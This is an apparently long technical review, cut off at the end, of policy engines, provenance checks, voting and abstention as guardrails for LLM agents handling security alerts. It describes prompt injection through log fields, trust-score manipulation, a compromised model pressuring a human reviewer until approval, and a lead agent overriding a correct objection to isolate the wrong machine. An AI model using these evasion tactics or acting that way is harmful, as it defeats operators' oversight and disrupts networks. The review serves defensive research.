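Losing the history is safe for an approval rule, because a missing approval blocks the action, but it can let a caller exceed a limit on the number of actions. AWS warns that the caller supplies the session identifier, so it can restart the count by starting a new session.

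Temporal rules also need a genuine event history. An approval is an earlier tool call that returned "approved", so a rule requiring one gives no protection if the agent can produce that result without a person. InfoQ reports that Dogwood's published code is for testing the language, and that anyone running it needs trustworthy timestamps, authenticated events and durable storage. AWS's tools for mathematically analysing Cedar rules do not work on temporal rules, which is why AWS made Dogwood a separate language.

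### When a model drafts the rules

Writing rules by hand is slow and error-prone, so several of these systems let a model draft them. Wang and colleagues tested this with o1, an OpenAI model from 2024. The rules o1 wrote caught 87% of risky programs in cases the model had not seen. For the household robot, 96% of the actions the rules stopped were hazardous, but the rules missed 29% of hazardous actions. The rules prevented violations in five of eight driving scenarios.

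Some of the faulty rules were too narrow and others too broad. A rule to protect sensitive files covered only the files named in the examples, and a speed limit for fog and rain applied only in the fast lane. A guideline against dangerous pouring became a ban on all pouring, which stopped the robot from watering a plant. A drafted SOC policy could fail in the same ways, by protecting only the domain controllers mentioned in the prompt or by forbidding isolation altogether.

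AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a more structured process, in which a model splits a policy document into single rules and sets aside any that the policy language cannot express, such as a requirement to use sound professional judgement. It translates the rest into that language, and a compiler checks the result for errors such as invalid syntax or references to tools that do not exist. AWS notes that passing this check does not confirm that the rule does what its author intended.

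Much of the difficulty in turning a response policy into executable rules comes from the original document. For example, to enforce the instruction "get recent approval before isolating an important server", code needs a list of important servers and a number of minutes in place of "recent". It also has to check that the approval was given for that server. Otherwise, permission to isolate the web server would also permit isolating a domain controller.

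A single word can change what a rule does. InfoQ describes a $5,000 limit on transfers and an agent that requests three $2,000 transfers at the same moment. A rule that adds up completed transfers allows all three, because none has completed yet, while a rule that adds up requested transfers blocks the third. Both versions are valid code, and both would enforce the limit if the transfers came one at a time.

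*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticizes *Progent* for relying on a model and prompt engineering to update its policies, and recommends that a separate model, isolated from the agent, evaluate the updates. Progent's solver already partly addresses this problem by preventing a manipulated update from adding permissions without approval. But the solver only compares the new policy with the old one, so if the first draft was too broad, every later version can be too broad as well.

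AWS's *start-policy-generation* recommends reviewing generated rules and running them in log-only mode, which records which actions they would have allowed or blocked but doesn't enforce the result. Such a trial soon exposes rules that would block ordinary work, but it exposes an overly permissive rule only if someone attempts the forbidden action during the trial. The team should therefore attempt forbidden actions itself, including isolating one server with an approval issued for another.

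## Rules based on asset importance, action budgets and the origin of evidence

A rule about isolating important servers works only if the policy engine has a current list of those servers. Other rules depend on how many actions the AI step has already taken, or on where the evidence for an action came from. Addington's prototype, Agent-Lock, combines all three kinds of rule. It sits between a model and the tools that isolate machines, block addresses and disable accounts, and denies any action the rules do not allow.

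### Seven registries and three verdicts

Agent-Lock's rules consult seven registries, several of them copied from systems that a large company already runs.

| Registry | Contents | Use in the web-server example |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | Each machine's tier, from 0 (most critical) to 3, and its owner | Is the server Tier-0? |
| Identities | Roles such as administrator or service account | Whose account would a proposal disable? |
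| Time | Business hours, change freezes, maintenance windows | Is the server under maintenance? |
| Change control | Tickets with approvers, scope and permitted actions | Did somebody approve work on it? |
| Budgets | Quotas of disruptive actions per machine and per account | How many has the server already had? |
| Topology | Connections that monitoring and login systems need | Would isolation cut off log collection? |
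| Provenance | A trust score for each source and field | How reliable is the User-Agent text? |

Before the model reads a log record, Agent-Lock strips instruction-like text from fields that outsiders can write to, and tags each field with its source. The model returns a structured proposal, and ordinary Python code gives one of three verdicts. "Allow" runs the action, "escalate" pages a person, and "block" returns an error to the model. The check took 54 milliseconds on average, compared with two to five seconds for the model's reply.

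### The guarantee for Tier-0 assets

Agent-Lock's strictest rule blocks all listed disruptive actions against Tier-0 assets. Addington's theorem states that a manipulated log record cannot get a disruptive action past this rule, but it covers only one such record per decision. That limit seems unnecessary, because manipulating a thousand records would not affect the rule either.

The theorem's assumptions are harder to satisfy. Treating unlisted machines as Tier-0 handles omissions from the inventory but not wrong entries. For example, the domain controller may be a virtual machine on a host that the inventory lists as Tier-2. Isolating the host would cut off the domain controller too, which would also violate the assumption that actions have only the side effects that Agent-Lock models.

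Addington also assumes that the attacker cannot alter the inventory. But if a company assigns tiers automatically from machine names, an intruder can influence the inventory without breaking into it. Addington's threat model includes attackers who imitate internal naming conventions. If an intruder renamed a compromised laptop to look like a domain controller, the rule could end up protecting the laptop.

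The list of disruptive actions also has gaps. Addington's examples are isolating a host, shutting one down, revoking a user and changing an access list. They omit blocking an address, although a firewall block on a domain controller's address can do as much damage as isolating the controller. Addington describes an agent that blocks the DNS server to stop data hidden in DNS lookups and thereby makes the network unusable.

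The published code covers less than the theorem because its Tier-0 rule checks only shutdowns and isolations. Adding revocations to the list of actions it checks would not be enough to protect user accounts correctly, because accounts are in a different registry from machines. If the code looked for an account among the machines, it would find nothing, treat the account as Tier-0 and block every revocation.

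Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, simulated the effect of missing rules. They assumed that an attacker fully controlled the model and scored the worst action in each run from 0 to 10 on their own severity scale. The average score was 0.69 with every rule in place, 1.62 when each rule had a 20% chance of being absent, and 3.21 when that chance was 40%.

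### Action budgets and reachability

An agent can do a lot of damage through actions that are each acceptable alone. The simplest protection is a rate limit. The system in *Causality Laundering* (2026) blocks any tool that an agent calls more than 100 times in a session. This stops a runaway loop, but it would still let an agent isolate 100 machines, which would seriously disrupt most companies.

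Agent-Lock's design has quotas for each machine and each account. These stop an agent from repeatedly restarting the web server, but it could still isolate 500 laptops once each without exceeding any quota. A team therefore also needs a limit on total actions across the company.

Agent-Lock also escalates when an agent takes more than three medium-risk actions within 60 seconds. An agent could take three a minute, or 180 an hour, without triggering this rule, so the rule needs a second limit over a longer period. Addington illustrates the need for the rule with an agent that kills a monitoring program and then makes a malicious change to an access list, but the rule as written would not catch this because it involves only two actions.

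The reachability rule blocks any sequence of actions that would disconnect an essential system, such as a log collector or the login service, from the SOC. To check this, the engine uses the topology registry's graph of the network to predict how the sequence would change it. Suppose two routers connect the log collector to the SOC. Isolating one would leave the collector connected, but isolating both would leave the SOC without logs. The reachability rule would block the second isolation, whereas the Tier-0 rule would miss it if neither router was Tier-0.

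This works only if the map includes every important dependency, programs as well as network links, because killing the logging program stops the logs but leaves the machine connected. Addington's experiments cover only checks on single proposals, not the quotas or the reachability rule.

### Trust scores that change with outcomes

For disruptive actions outside Tier-0, Agent-Lock's design requires evidence from a source whose trust score exceeds a threshold. Each combination of source and field has a score *τ* between 0 and 1. After an action runs, the score becomes

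*τ*′ = (1 − *η*)*τ* + *ηy*,

where *η* sets how fast scores change. The outcome *y* is 1 if it was good, for instance because later evidence confirmed the attack and the action was safe, and 0 if it was bad.

Addington gives no values for *η* or the threshold. If *η* is 0.1 and the threshold is 0.8, a field that starts at 0.5 passes after nine good outcomes in a row. One bad outcome then lowers it to about 0.73.

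An attacker could exploit this by sending nine crude attacks with truthful User-Agent text, which would raise that field's score, and then putting a lie in the tenth. Addington proves that bad outcomes can only shrink the set of allowed actions, and that the Tier-0 rule holds whatever the scores are. However, good outcomes expand that set on machines outside Tier 0. A team could prevent this attack by capping the score of any outsider-written field below the threshold.

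Trust scores can also get stuck below the threshold, because Agent-Lock updates them only after it has carried out an action. If a faulty log forwarder's score drops below the threshold, the engine blocks the actions that depend on that forwarder, so its score has little chance to recover after somebody repairs it.

### Fifty synthetic incidents

Addington tested the rules for single proposals with GPT-4, a model from 2023, on 50 synthetic cases, running each five times. The set included 20 real threats, 15 cases of unusual but harmless activity, and 15 hostile cases, of which ten were prompt injections and five were forged logs that implicated an internal machine.

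| Result | Model alone | Schema check only | Agent-Lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct response to a real threat | 98% | 96% | 94% |
| Wrong or destructive action, harmless cases | 14% | 10% | 0% |
| Wrong or destructive action, hostile cases | 22% | 18% | 0% |

Agent-Lock's 6% false rejection rate would correspond to six of the 100 runs on real threats. Addington then switched off the provenance check and reran the ten injection cases. Eight succeeded, compared with none when the check was on.

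That result is hard to reconcile with the 18% for the schema check, which doesn't use provenance either and so should let through at least as many injections. Eight injections alone would be more than half of the 15 hostile cases.

The denominators may explain the difference. Fifteen cases run five times make 75 runs, and no whole number of runs out of 75 rounds to 22%, 18%, 14% or 10%. But these percentages are exactly 11, 9, 7 and 5 cases out of 50. If Addington divided by all 50 cases, the schema check let through nine of the 15 hostile ones, or 60%. Those nine could be the eight injections and one forged log. The unprotected model would then have failed in 73% of hostile cases, so Agent-Lock's benefit would be larger than the table suggests.

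Alternatively, the second test may have counted an injection as successful if it worked in any of five runs. This would allow a lower rate per run but would not explain the fractional counts. Agent-Lock's own result is zero under either interpretation, but 15 hostile cases are too few to show that its failure rate is close to zero.

### Who writes the source label

Most injections succeeded without the provenance check, but the check relies on the model to report where its evidence came from. The published code reads the source from the first item in the proposal's list of evidence, which the model writes. A model that had followed planted text could name the company's endpoint security product as its source, and the code would look up that product's score. The good result on ten injections therefore depends on a misled model still naming the correct source. Addington does not describe any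 of the test cases as an attempt to make the model misreport it.

The code is also narrower than the design in two ways. It checks provenance only for proposals to block an address, while the design requires trusted evidence for every high-impact action. It also looks up one score for a whole product, while the design scores each field. This matters because an endpoint product records both process numbers, which the operating system assigns, and command lines, which an intruder can write.

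Each proposal cites a log entry. Code could fetch that entry to verify that it exists and identify its source, without relying on the model. This check would not establish that the entry supports the action.

*Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (2026) compares two ways to enforce labels that record where data came from. In one, the model sees the labels and must itself refuse to act on untrusted data. In the other, code outside the model works out which sources contributed to an action and denies the action if any origin is unknown, so this design, unlike the first, still works when the model ignores its instructions.

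Nguyen applies outside enforcement to a SOC. The attacker can only generate logged activity on a monitored machine, and tries to make the SOC carry out a harmful action. Nguyen's defence, provenance-bound actuator gating, requires every argument of a privileged action to come from a trusted field that code has parsed and labelled. It rejects an address that appears only in the model's reasoning. On a deployed system, attackers hijacked the undefended configuration in three of eight scenarios, once by making it block the network gateway. They succeeded in none with the full defence. Eight scenarios with one model on one system are too few to rule out chance.

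### Labels for each argument

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, describe PACT, which applies the same idea to tools in general. PACT assigns each argument a role, such as target, command or content, and sets a minimum level of trust for each role. Every value keeps a list of the sources that contributed to it. When an agent combines values, the result has the lowest trust level among them:

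*τ*(combined) = min(*τ*₁, *τ*₂).

In the web-server example, the justification for isolating the server could include the User-Agent text, which an analyst might need, but the isolation target could not come from that text.

Fan and colleagues evaluate this rule separately from the labels it relies on. With correct labels, PACT made the right decision in all 17 diagnostic scenarios. When software had to infer the labels, it identified the origin correctly only 77.4% of the time on 20 real tools. PACT also needed to track origins across several steps. Without this tracking, the share of attacks blocked in a controlled test fell from 100% to 80%, because untrusted text lost its label when it passed through an intermediate tool.

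PACT also stops some legitimate work. In tests of general office tasks with three models, no attack succeeded, but the agents completed 38% to 46% of ordinary tasks, compared with 46% to 60% without a defence.

In a SOC, the target of an action nearly always comes from telemetry, whereas in office work the user's request can supply a trusted target, such as the recipient of an email. Somebody therefore has to decide which telemetry to trust. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing systems under-specify this decision and that deployments will fail at this point. It adds that code outside a model cannot observe how the model turned untrusted text into an argument.

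For addresses and machine names, a team can avoid much of this problem by having the model choose from targets that code has extracted only from trusted fields in the incident, though the model can still choose the wrong one.

The agents in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) made this kind of mistake in a simulated incident. The lead agent isolated one VPN gateway, although the record of running programs showed that the intruder was on the other. An analyst agent correctly objected, but the lead refused to change the target, and the final record still named the wrong machine. Both gateways existed and presumably had the same tier, so an asset rule could not have distinguished them. Code that took the target from the record of running programs would have selected the right one.

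### Evidence before containment

A rule can also require the agent to obtain trusted evidence about a target before it acts. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) measured how often models do this when no rule requires it. Four models from late 2025 each handled 40 simulated incidents in which some of the evidence contained planted text. The models could search logs, isolate machines, block domains and reset accounts while a simulated attacker kept advancing.

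| Model | Containment actions taken after checking trusted evidence | Incidents with at least one wrong containment |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 37.5% | 82.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39.2% | 45.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 42.9% | 57.5% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 54.2% | 65.0% |

All four models identified the real threat when they acted, but they often also took containment actions against targets that posed no threat. GPT-5.2 typically took its first containment action at step 4 of 15.

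A policy engine that enforced the evidence requirement would have stopped between 46% and 62% of the containment actions. Some of those were correct, so the agent would have had to check the evidence and propose them again. The requirement would not prevent every mistake. In the table, DeepSeek checked most often but had more incidents with a mistake than two of the other models. Barnes counts only whether a model fetched trusted evidence about the target, so a model can fetch a reliable record showing that a machine is healthy, isolate it anyway and still be counted as having checked.

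### A server whose importance has changed

Agent-Lock copies the inventory once an hour and then caches each machine's tier for up to 60 minutes. Together these delays can leave a tier out of date for almost two hours, as in this variant of the web-server example:

1. At 9:00, Agent-Lock copies the inventory, which lists the web server as Tier-2.
2. At 9:01, the company's login server fails. Staff move the login service to the web server and immediately change its entry to Tier-0.
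3. At 9:59, the engine checks an unrelated proposal about the web server. It reads the old tier from the 9:00 copy and caches it until 10:59.
4. At 10:00, Agent-Lock copies the corrected inventory, but the cached tier stays in use.
5. At 10:45, the model proposes isolating the web server. The engine finds "Tier-2" in the cache and allows it, which locks out the whole company.

Nobody attacked the inventory, and the staff updated it promptly. The rule that treats machines missing from the inventory as Tier-0 does not help, because the server has an entry. In practice, people often update an inventory days late, which no caching policy can correct.

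The engine could easily remove the delay inside Agent-Lock by reading the live inventory before any disruptive action and using the cache for everything else. Disruptive actions are rare, and a slower lookup matters little when the model already takes several seconds. If the inventory is unreachable, the engine could escalate any proposal that relies on an entry more than a few minutes old. Addington lists stale inventory data and change tickets among the conditions still to be stress-tested.

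Stale addresses cause a similar problem. In Addington's sample proposal the target is a network address, and many networks reassign addresses. If the address has moved from the intruder's laptop to another machine since the alert fired, the engine checks and isolates the wrong machine. Naming the target by a permanent machine identifier avoids this.

### An intruder on a domain controller

The Tier-0 rule can also fail when all its data is correct. Suppose the intruder uses the web server to reach a domain controller. The model finds strong evidence of this and proposes isolating the domain controller. The engine blocks the proposal because the rule never lets the automation isolate that kind of machine, even when an intruder is on it.

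Attackers breach a domain controller in more than 78% of human-operated attacks, and in 35% a domain controller is the main machine spreading the ransomware, according to Microsoft figures in THE Journal's *Reports Point to Domain Controllers as Prime Ransomware Targets* (2025). Microsoft's *How cyberattackers exploit domain controllers using ransomware* (2025) describes an attack on a small manufacturer in which the intruders probably entered through its remote-access system, obtained an administrator's credentials for the whole network, and used them to log in to the domain controller.

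Agent-Lock's "block" verdict makes this worse, because the engine sends an error to the model and logs the event but does not page anyone. "Escalate" would be a better verdict for a well-supported proposal against a Tier-0 asset, but it would weaken the guarantee. A disruptive action could reach the asset if a person approved it, and that person may be wrong.

The simulation by Aljumaily and colleagues suggests why escalation should not replace the other rules. With a human reviewer and no policy engine, a fully compromised model kept submitting requests until the reviewer approved a severe action, in every run. Allowing one request per run and automatically refusing the rest reduced this to 17.3% of runs. The reviewer's error rate was an assumption, so these figures only illustrate the mechanism. In a SOC, automatic refusal could also leave a real intruder in place if the first request was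 a false alarm. A team could instead combine repeated requests about one machine into a single case, and escalate only when trusted sources support the proposal.

Roy and Singh weigh containment against business impact instead of exempting critical machines, and send any response plan with a high projected impact to an analyst. This review is needed because the score alone would not protect a domain controller. With their weights, the maximum business impact lowers the score by only 0.3. Isolating a domain controller, with a containment value of 0.95 and the maximum impact, would score 0.365. A nearly harmless action with a containment value of 0.5 and an impact of 0.05 would score lower, at 0.335.

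Microsoft's Defender product acts sooner to protect important assets. According to Microsoft's own figures, information about critical assets let Defender disrupt attacks on them several days earlier in 40% of the incidents where it intervened. Defender can also contain an asset without fully isolating it. For domain controllers and DNS and DHCP servers, which the rest of the network needs to function, it blocks the attacker's activity and is meant to keep the essential service running.

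A policy engine could offer the same choice. When trusted evidence shows that the intruder is on the domain controller, the engine could automatically cut the connection from the web server and page an analyst to decide on full isolation. The domain controller would keep handling logins while the analyst decided, but the intruder could also keep using any other access they had already set up there.

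## Second opinions, confidence thresholds and abstention

A policy engine can check whether an action is permitted, but not whether the conclusion behind it is right. If a model wrongly classifies the request to the web server as harmless, it closes the alert, and no rule about isolation applies. Other guardrails test the conclusion. The model can review its own answer, or investigate several times and take a vote. A separate model can judge the answer, software can simulate the proposed action, and code can refuse to act when confidence is too low. Most of these checks rely on a model's judgement, and none gives a guarantee like the Tier-0 rule's.

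### Five ways to investigate an alert

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* compares several of these checks on ALERT-BENCH, an October 2026 benchmark that replays four days of recorded company telemetry, including a multi-stage attack, through a working SIEM. The model had to search the SIEM for evidence on each of 1,247 alerts, including 225 related to the attack, and then close or escalate the alert. All five methods used GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025.

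| Method | How it reaches a decision | Attack alerts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes a few searches, then answers | 40.4% |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticises and revises its answer | 51% |
| ReAct | Chooses each search after reading the last result | 52% |
| Self-Consistency | Runs ReAct three times and takes a majority vote | 54.2% |
| Chain-of-Verification | Writes and answers checking questions, then revises | 70.2% |

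The figures for Self-Refine and ReAct follow from the paper's other counts. The simplest method missed the fewest attacks and used the fewest tokens, about 5,000 per alert compared with 33,000 for Chain-of-Verification.

Self-review introduced more errors than it fixed. Self-Refine corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 correct ones wrong, mostly by escalating harmless alerts. Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 and made 132 wrong, and it reduced the number of attacks caught from 121 to 67. In 74 of Self-Refine's 95 changes, the model had retrieved no new record and was only reinterpreting what it had already read. A team could let a review change a decision only when the review cites new evidence, though nobody has tested that rule on this benchmark.

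The models also tended to treat an empty search as evidence of safety. ReAct closed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, but 30.3% when at least one did. An empty result may only mean that the model ran the wrong search. In the web-server example, a search for outgoing connections over the wrong five minutes would find nothing, whether or not the exploit worked.

Code outside the model could keep open any alert for which every search came back empty. Across the five methods, that rule would have sent an analyst 211 of the 602 missed attacks, along with 937 harmless alerts that the models had closed correctly. The other 391 attacks would still have been missed, because in those cases the model had found records and misjudged them.

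Newer models may need less help. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 recognised nearly all the false alarms and most of the real attacks in two sets totalling 135 alerts. But each alert came with the relevant network recording, so the model did not have to work out what to search for.

### A challenger and a judge

The ALERT-BENCH researchers designed AIDA, a system that divides triage between four components:

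1. The Strategist, a language model, decides what to search for. After at most five searches it must commit to a verdict and cite its evidence.
2. The Executor, which is ordinary code, runs the searches and writes the results to a ledger that nobody can edit. It records an empty result differently from a failed search.
3. The Adversary, a separate model call, receives the verdict and the evidence but not the Strategist's reasoning. It looks for contradictions, unsupported claims and missing evidence.
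4. The Judge, another call, decides the case or orders a further round of searches, up to three rounds in total. To close an alert, it needs a positive sign that the activity was harmless or an investigation thorough enough to justify closing it.

AIDA missed seven of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%) and escalated 18.4% of all alerts, mostly because attacks made up 18% of the sample. Of the 230 alerts it escalated, 12 were harmless, which gives a false positive rate of about 1.2% of all harmless alerts. At that rate, analysts in a SOC with 10,000 alerts a day and one real attack among them would receive about 117 harmless alerts a day. Triage would cost roughly $1,090 a day at the reported $0.109 per alert.

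According to the paper's counts, the Adversary and the Judge did not cause the drop in missed attacks. The Judge overturned the Strategist 31 times, each time correctly stopping the escalation of a harmless alert. The Strategist's verdicts alone would therefore have missed the same seven attacks, with 43 false alarms instead of 12. The Judge also never ordered a second round in this test, so it did not uncover any missing evidence.

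A smaller test on 300 alerts, 54 of them attacks, gives a similar picture:

| Components that judge the alert | Attacks caught | False alarms | Tokens per alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategist | 50 | 5 | 6,737 |
| Strategist and Adversary | 51 | 9 | 14,589 |
| Strategist and Judge | 52 | 4 | 15,383 |
| All three | 50 | 1 | 36,988 |

The full system used more than five times as many tokens as the Strategist alone but caught the same number of attacks. Its overall advantage was within the margin of error.

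Most of the improvement over the five earlier methods must therefore come from how the Strategist investigates. Its prompt states that wrongly closing an alert is the more serious mistake, that a search that finds nothing is not evidence of safety, and that the alert's own text may be the only sign of a scan. The researchers adjusted the prompts using 170 other alerts from the same recording. They do not report giving Direct-Prompt the same instructions, which would be the obvious comparison.

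Performance also depends heavily on the underlying model. Qwen3.5 9B, a small open model, did as well as GPT-4.1 in the full system. Llama 3.1 8B caught only five of the 54 attacks, and its extra rounds of investigation corrected 18 decisions but made 33 correct ones wrong.

### Two rules that outscore the system

The benchmark's list of alerts by detection rule reveals a much simpler way to get a high score. One rule, for web requests that the server rejected with a "400" error, produced 187 attack alerts and no harmless ones. Another, for repeated errors of this kind from one source, produced 33 attack alerts and no harmless ones. Suppose a program escalated every alert from these two rules and closed everything else. It would catch 220 attacks, miss five and raise no false alarms. The F1 score, which combines recall with the share of escalations that are correct, would be

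2 × 220 / (2 × 220 + 0 + 5) ≈ 0.989.

AIDA scored 0.958, and the best of the five earlier methods scored 0.744. The two-rule program would also miss fewer attacks than AIDA (2.2% compared with 3.1%) and would run no searches.

This undermines the idea that a score of 0.958 demonstrates skilled investigation. A model could get most of the way to that score by treating 400 errors as more suspicious, which is roughly what the advice about the alert's own text encourages. Also, all but five of the 225 attack alerts came from just two bursts of scanning, one that guessed directory names and one that probed WordPress for weaknesses, so the paper's confidence intervals are probably too narrow.

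The five alerts outside those bursts are the harder cases. Three came from a scan for network services and two from an intruder gaining administrator rights, which is far more serious than a rejected web request. AIDA caught one of the five. But three of its seven misses in total had log lines identical to harmless ones except for the time and process number, so the alert text alone could not have distinguished them.

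The models' mistakes still count despite the two-rule program. Choosing those rules requires knowing the answers, and on most networks broken links and faulty software also cause 400 errors. The models had no access to the labels, but they closed at least 40% of the attack alerts even though the attacks in this sample were unusually easy to separate. The self-review findings also hold, because they compare each method's decisions on the same alerts before and after the review.

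In a second recording, which offers a partial check, AIDA caught 19 of 20 attack alerts and raised two false alarms among 317 harmless ones. In the attack it missed, the Strategist searched for a web address that appeared only once in a long scan and found only the original alert. The Adversary and the Judge accepted the same thin evidence. The paper gives no full breakdown by detection rule for this recording, so it's unclear whether a similar shortcut would work. A stronger benchmark would include many harmless 400 errors and the score of a rule-only baseline.

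### Votes from one model and from several

A majority vote helps only if a single run is right more often than not. If each run errs independently with probability *p*, a majority of three errs with probability

3*p*² − 2*p*³.

If three runs err independently, a majority vote among them lowers an error rate of 20% to 10.4% but raises one of 52% to 53%. ReAct missed about 52% of the attack alerts, so it is unsurprising that a vote among three runs did slightly worse.

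For triage, a team could instead escalate an alert if any investigator flags it. Between them, the five ALERT-BENCH methods flagged 199 of the 225 attack alerts, a recall of 88.4%, but they also flagged 143 of the 1,022 harmless alerts, or 14%. In a busy SOC, that rate would mean well over a thousand false escalations a day.

He and Yu (2026), in *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, tested votes across different models. In their system an agent proposes a change to cloud infrastructure, such as opening a firewall or deleting old backups. A panel of two, four or seven models then reviews it, with more reviewers for riskier changes. Each reviewer has a role, such as database administrator or security auditor, and can read the evidence but not change anything. The panel approves a change when the combined weight of the approving votes is large enough:

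Σ *w*ᵢ*c*ᵢ ≥ *τ*, summed over the reviewers that approve.

Here *w*ᵢ is the reviewer's authority on the subject, *c*ᵢ is a confidence value based partly on its past accuracy, and *τ* rises with the possible damage. A specialist reviewer can also veto the change. Separate code checks the votes' signatures and recomputes who should have been on the panel before carrying out the change.

| Check | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
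|---|---|---|
| Written rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| Proposing model reviews its own change | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Panel using one model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| Panel of different models | 0.3% | 3.1% |

The 0.3% corresponds to about two approvals in 600 trials. The comparison overstates the benefit of diversity. The single-model panel used a compact, fast model for every reviewer, whereas the mixed panel could also use two frontier models, so some of the improvement may come from stronger reviewers. The scenarios were synthetic, and the cases used to set the weights came from the same templates as the test cases. When He and Yu simulated reviewers whose errors fully coincided, the mixed panel approved 8.4% of unsafe changes.

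Real models' errors do coincide to a considerable degree. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the overlap is greater among more accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391 between the errors of nine models that judged texts. With *k* judges and average correlation *φ*, the number of independent votes they are worth is

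*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*),

which comes to 2.18 for the nine. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, where independent judges would almost never have failed together. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, while the best single model managed 90.5%. Neither study involves security work, so the numbers may not carry over.

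Reviewers chosen for low correlation can still all fail on the same cases. He and Yu limit the correlation between each pair of reviewers, but *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) points out that pairwise correlations don't determine how often all the reviewers fail at once. Suppose three reviewers each err half the time and every pair is uncorrelated. All three could fail together a quarter of the time or never, depending on how their errors overlap. When every reviewer gets a case wrong, no method of choosing among their answers can get it right, so a team has to measure directly how often this happens on its own alerts.

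An attacker can also deliberately cause every member of a panel to make the same error. They all read the same log, so a false explanation of the activity in the User-Agent field reaches each of them.

### Refusing to act when predictions disagree

A system can also abstain, which means that it declines to choose and asks for more information. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model*, apply this to recovery after an attack. At each step the model proposes three candidate actions and predicts how much longer recovery would take after each one. Code turns the spread of the predictions into a consistency score between 0 and 1:

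*λ* = exp(−(*β*/*N*) Σ (*T*ᵢ − *T̄*)²),

where *N* is the number of candidates, *T*ᵢ the predicted remaining time after candidate *i*, *T̄* the average prediction, and *β* a constant set to 0.9. If *λ* is above a threshold, the system picks the action with the shortest predicted recovery. Otherwise it abstains, collects feedback on the action it would have chosen, adds the feedback to the prompt and asks for new candidates.

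In the paper's example, the three candidate actions are isolating a database server, blocking an address and updating the firewall rules, with predicted times of 10, 12 and 11 steps. These average 11 and give a score of about 0.55. The paper describes the predictions as similar, but the system would abstain at the threshold of 0.9 used in the experiments. If predictions are whole numbers, all three must be identical to pass, because even 11, 11 and 12 score only 0.82.

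The score measures whether the predicted times agree, not whether the actions do. Three incompatible actions with the same predicted time would count as perfectly consistent, and so would three predictions based on the same false log entry.

Hammar and colleagues call an action hallucinated if it does not shorten the expected recovery. They set the threshold using 100 sets of candidate actions from which the system would have chosen a hallucinated one. To keep the risk at or below *κ*, the threshold must be high enough to block at least ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *κ*)⌉ of these *n* sets, which is 96 of the 100 when *κ* = 0.05. If a new hallucinated case comes from the same distribution as the 100, independently of them, the chance that it passes is then at most 5%.

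This bound is narrower than it sounds:

- It limits how many hallucinated choices pass, not how many of the passing choices are hallucinated. If half the choices were hallucinated and 5% of those passed, but the strict threshold let through only 20% of the sound ones, a fifth of the actions taken would still be hallucinated.
- It covers one attempt, while the system tries again after each abstention. If three hallucinated choices in a row each had a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one would pass is 14%.
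- Feedback changes the prompt, so later candidates may no longer resemble the calibration cases.
- An action can speed up recovery and still be unacceptable, for example because it takes a hospital's records offline.

On 25 recorded incidents, the system needed 12.02 actions on average to recover, compared with 16.21 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the three larger models tested. Removing abstention raised the hallucination rate from 2% to 6%. The design allows feedback from a digital twin, a virtual copy of the network where the system can try an action safely. In the experiment, however, the feedback was a written explanation of why the action would or would not work, so the results don't establish how useful feedback from a digital twin would be. About half of the requests for feedback were unnecessary.

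### Simulating the action first

The predictions in that system come from the same model that proposes the actions. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, in *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination*, describe an earlier planner that goes further and has the model simulate whole recoveries. They prove that it will choose a useful action, provided that at least one candidate is useful and

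*δ* > 2*ηJ*(*J̃* + 1).

In this condition, *δ* is the smallest improvement a useful action makes, *J* and *J̃* are the longest true and predicted recovery times, and *η*, which ranges from 0 to 2, measures the error in the model's predictions. If a useful action saves at least one step and recovery never takes more than ten steps, *η* must be below about 0.0045. Few models are likely to predict the effects of an intrusion that accurately. Planning can help even when the condition isn't met, and in the tests it cut the average recovery time from 20.87 time units to 13.46. The paper still describes human oversight as necessary for critical decisions.

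A simulator separate from the language model would avoid this circularity. Gopali, Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Agentic Control*, tried this with data from a water treatment testbed, where an attack could make a tank overflow. A forecasting model predicts the water level. If the forecast exceeds 1,000 mm, a language model proposes three ways to drain the tank, each with a rate *μ* (a negative number) and a duration *d*. Code then adjusts the forecast *ŷ* at each time step *t* to

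*ŷ*ₜ + *μ* × min(*t* + 1, *d*)

and selects the option with the lowest peak.

The system prevented five breaches in 15 trials, while versions with two other forecasting models prevented four and two. These counts cannot be compared fairly because each forecaster predicted a different number of breaches. The main system prevented five of the eight it predicted, and one of the others prevented all four it predicted. More importantly, a breach counted as prevented whenever the adjusted forecast stayed below 1,000 mm, and no trial involved draining a real tank or running a physical model of one.

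The formula also makes every draining action look helpful, since it always subtracts water. It can catch a proposal to fill the tank, but so would checking whether *μ* is negative. It cannot detect a stuck valve or increased inflow, and the score does not penalise draining too much. Gopali and colleagues acknowledge that the formula leaves out such effects and suggest replacing it with a calibrated simulator.

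A SOC can do better for some questions. Addington's reachability rule is a simple simulation that gives a definite answer on whether an isolation would cut off the log collector. Predicting how an intruder will react is much harder.

### Guarantees that inaction can satisfy

A threshold can also look safe simply because the system hardly ever acts. Li (2026), in *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions*, studies models that assign an attack technique to each alert and pass uncertain cases to an analyst. A calibration step keeps every technique that scores well enough, and the system acts only if exactly one is left. This limits *R*, the share of all alerts that the system handles automatically and gets wrong. But

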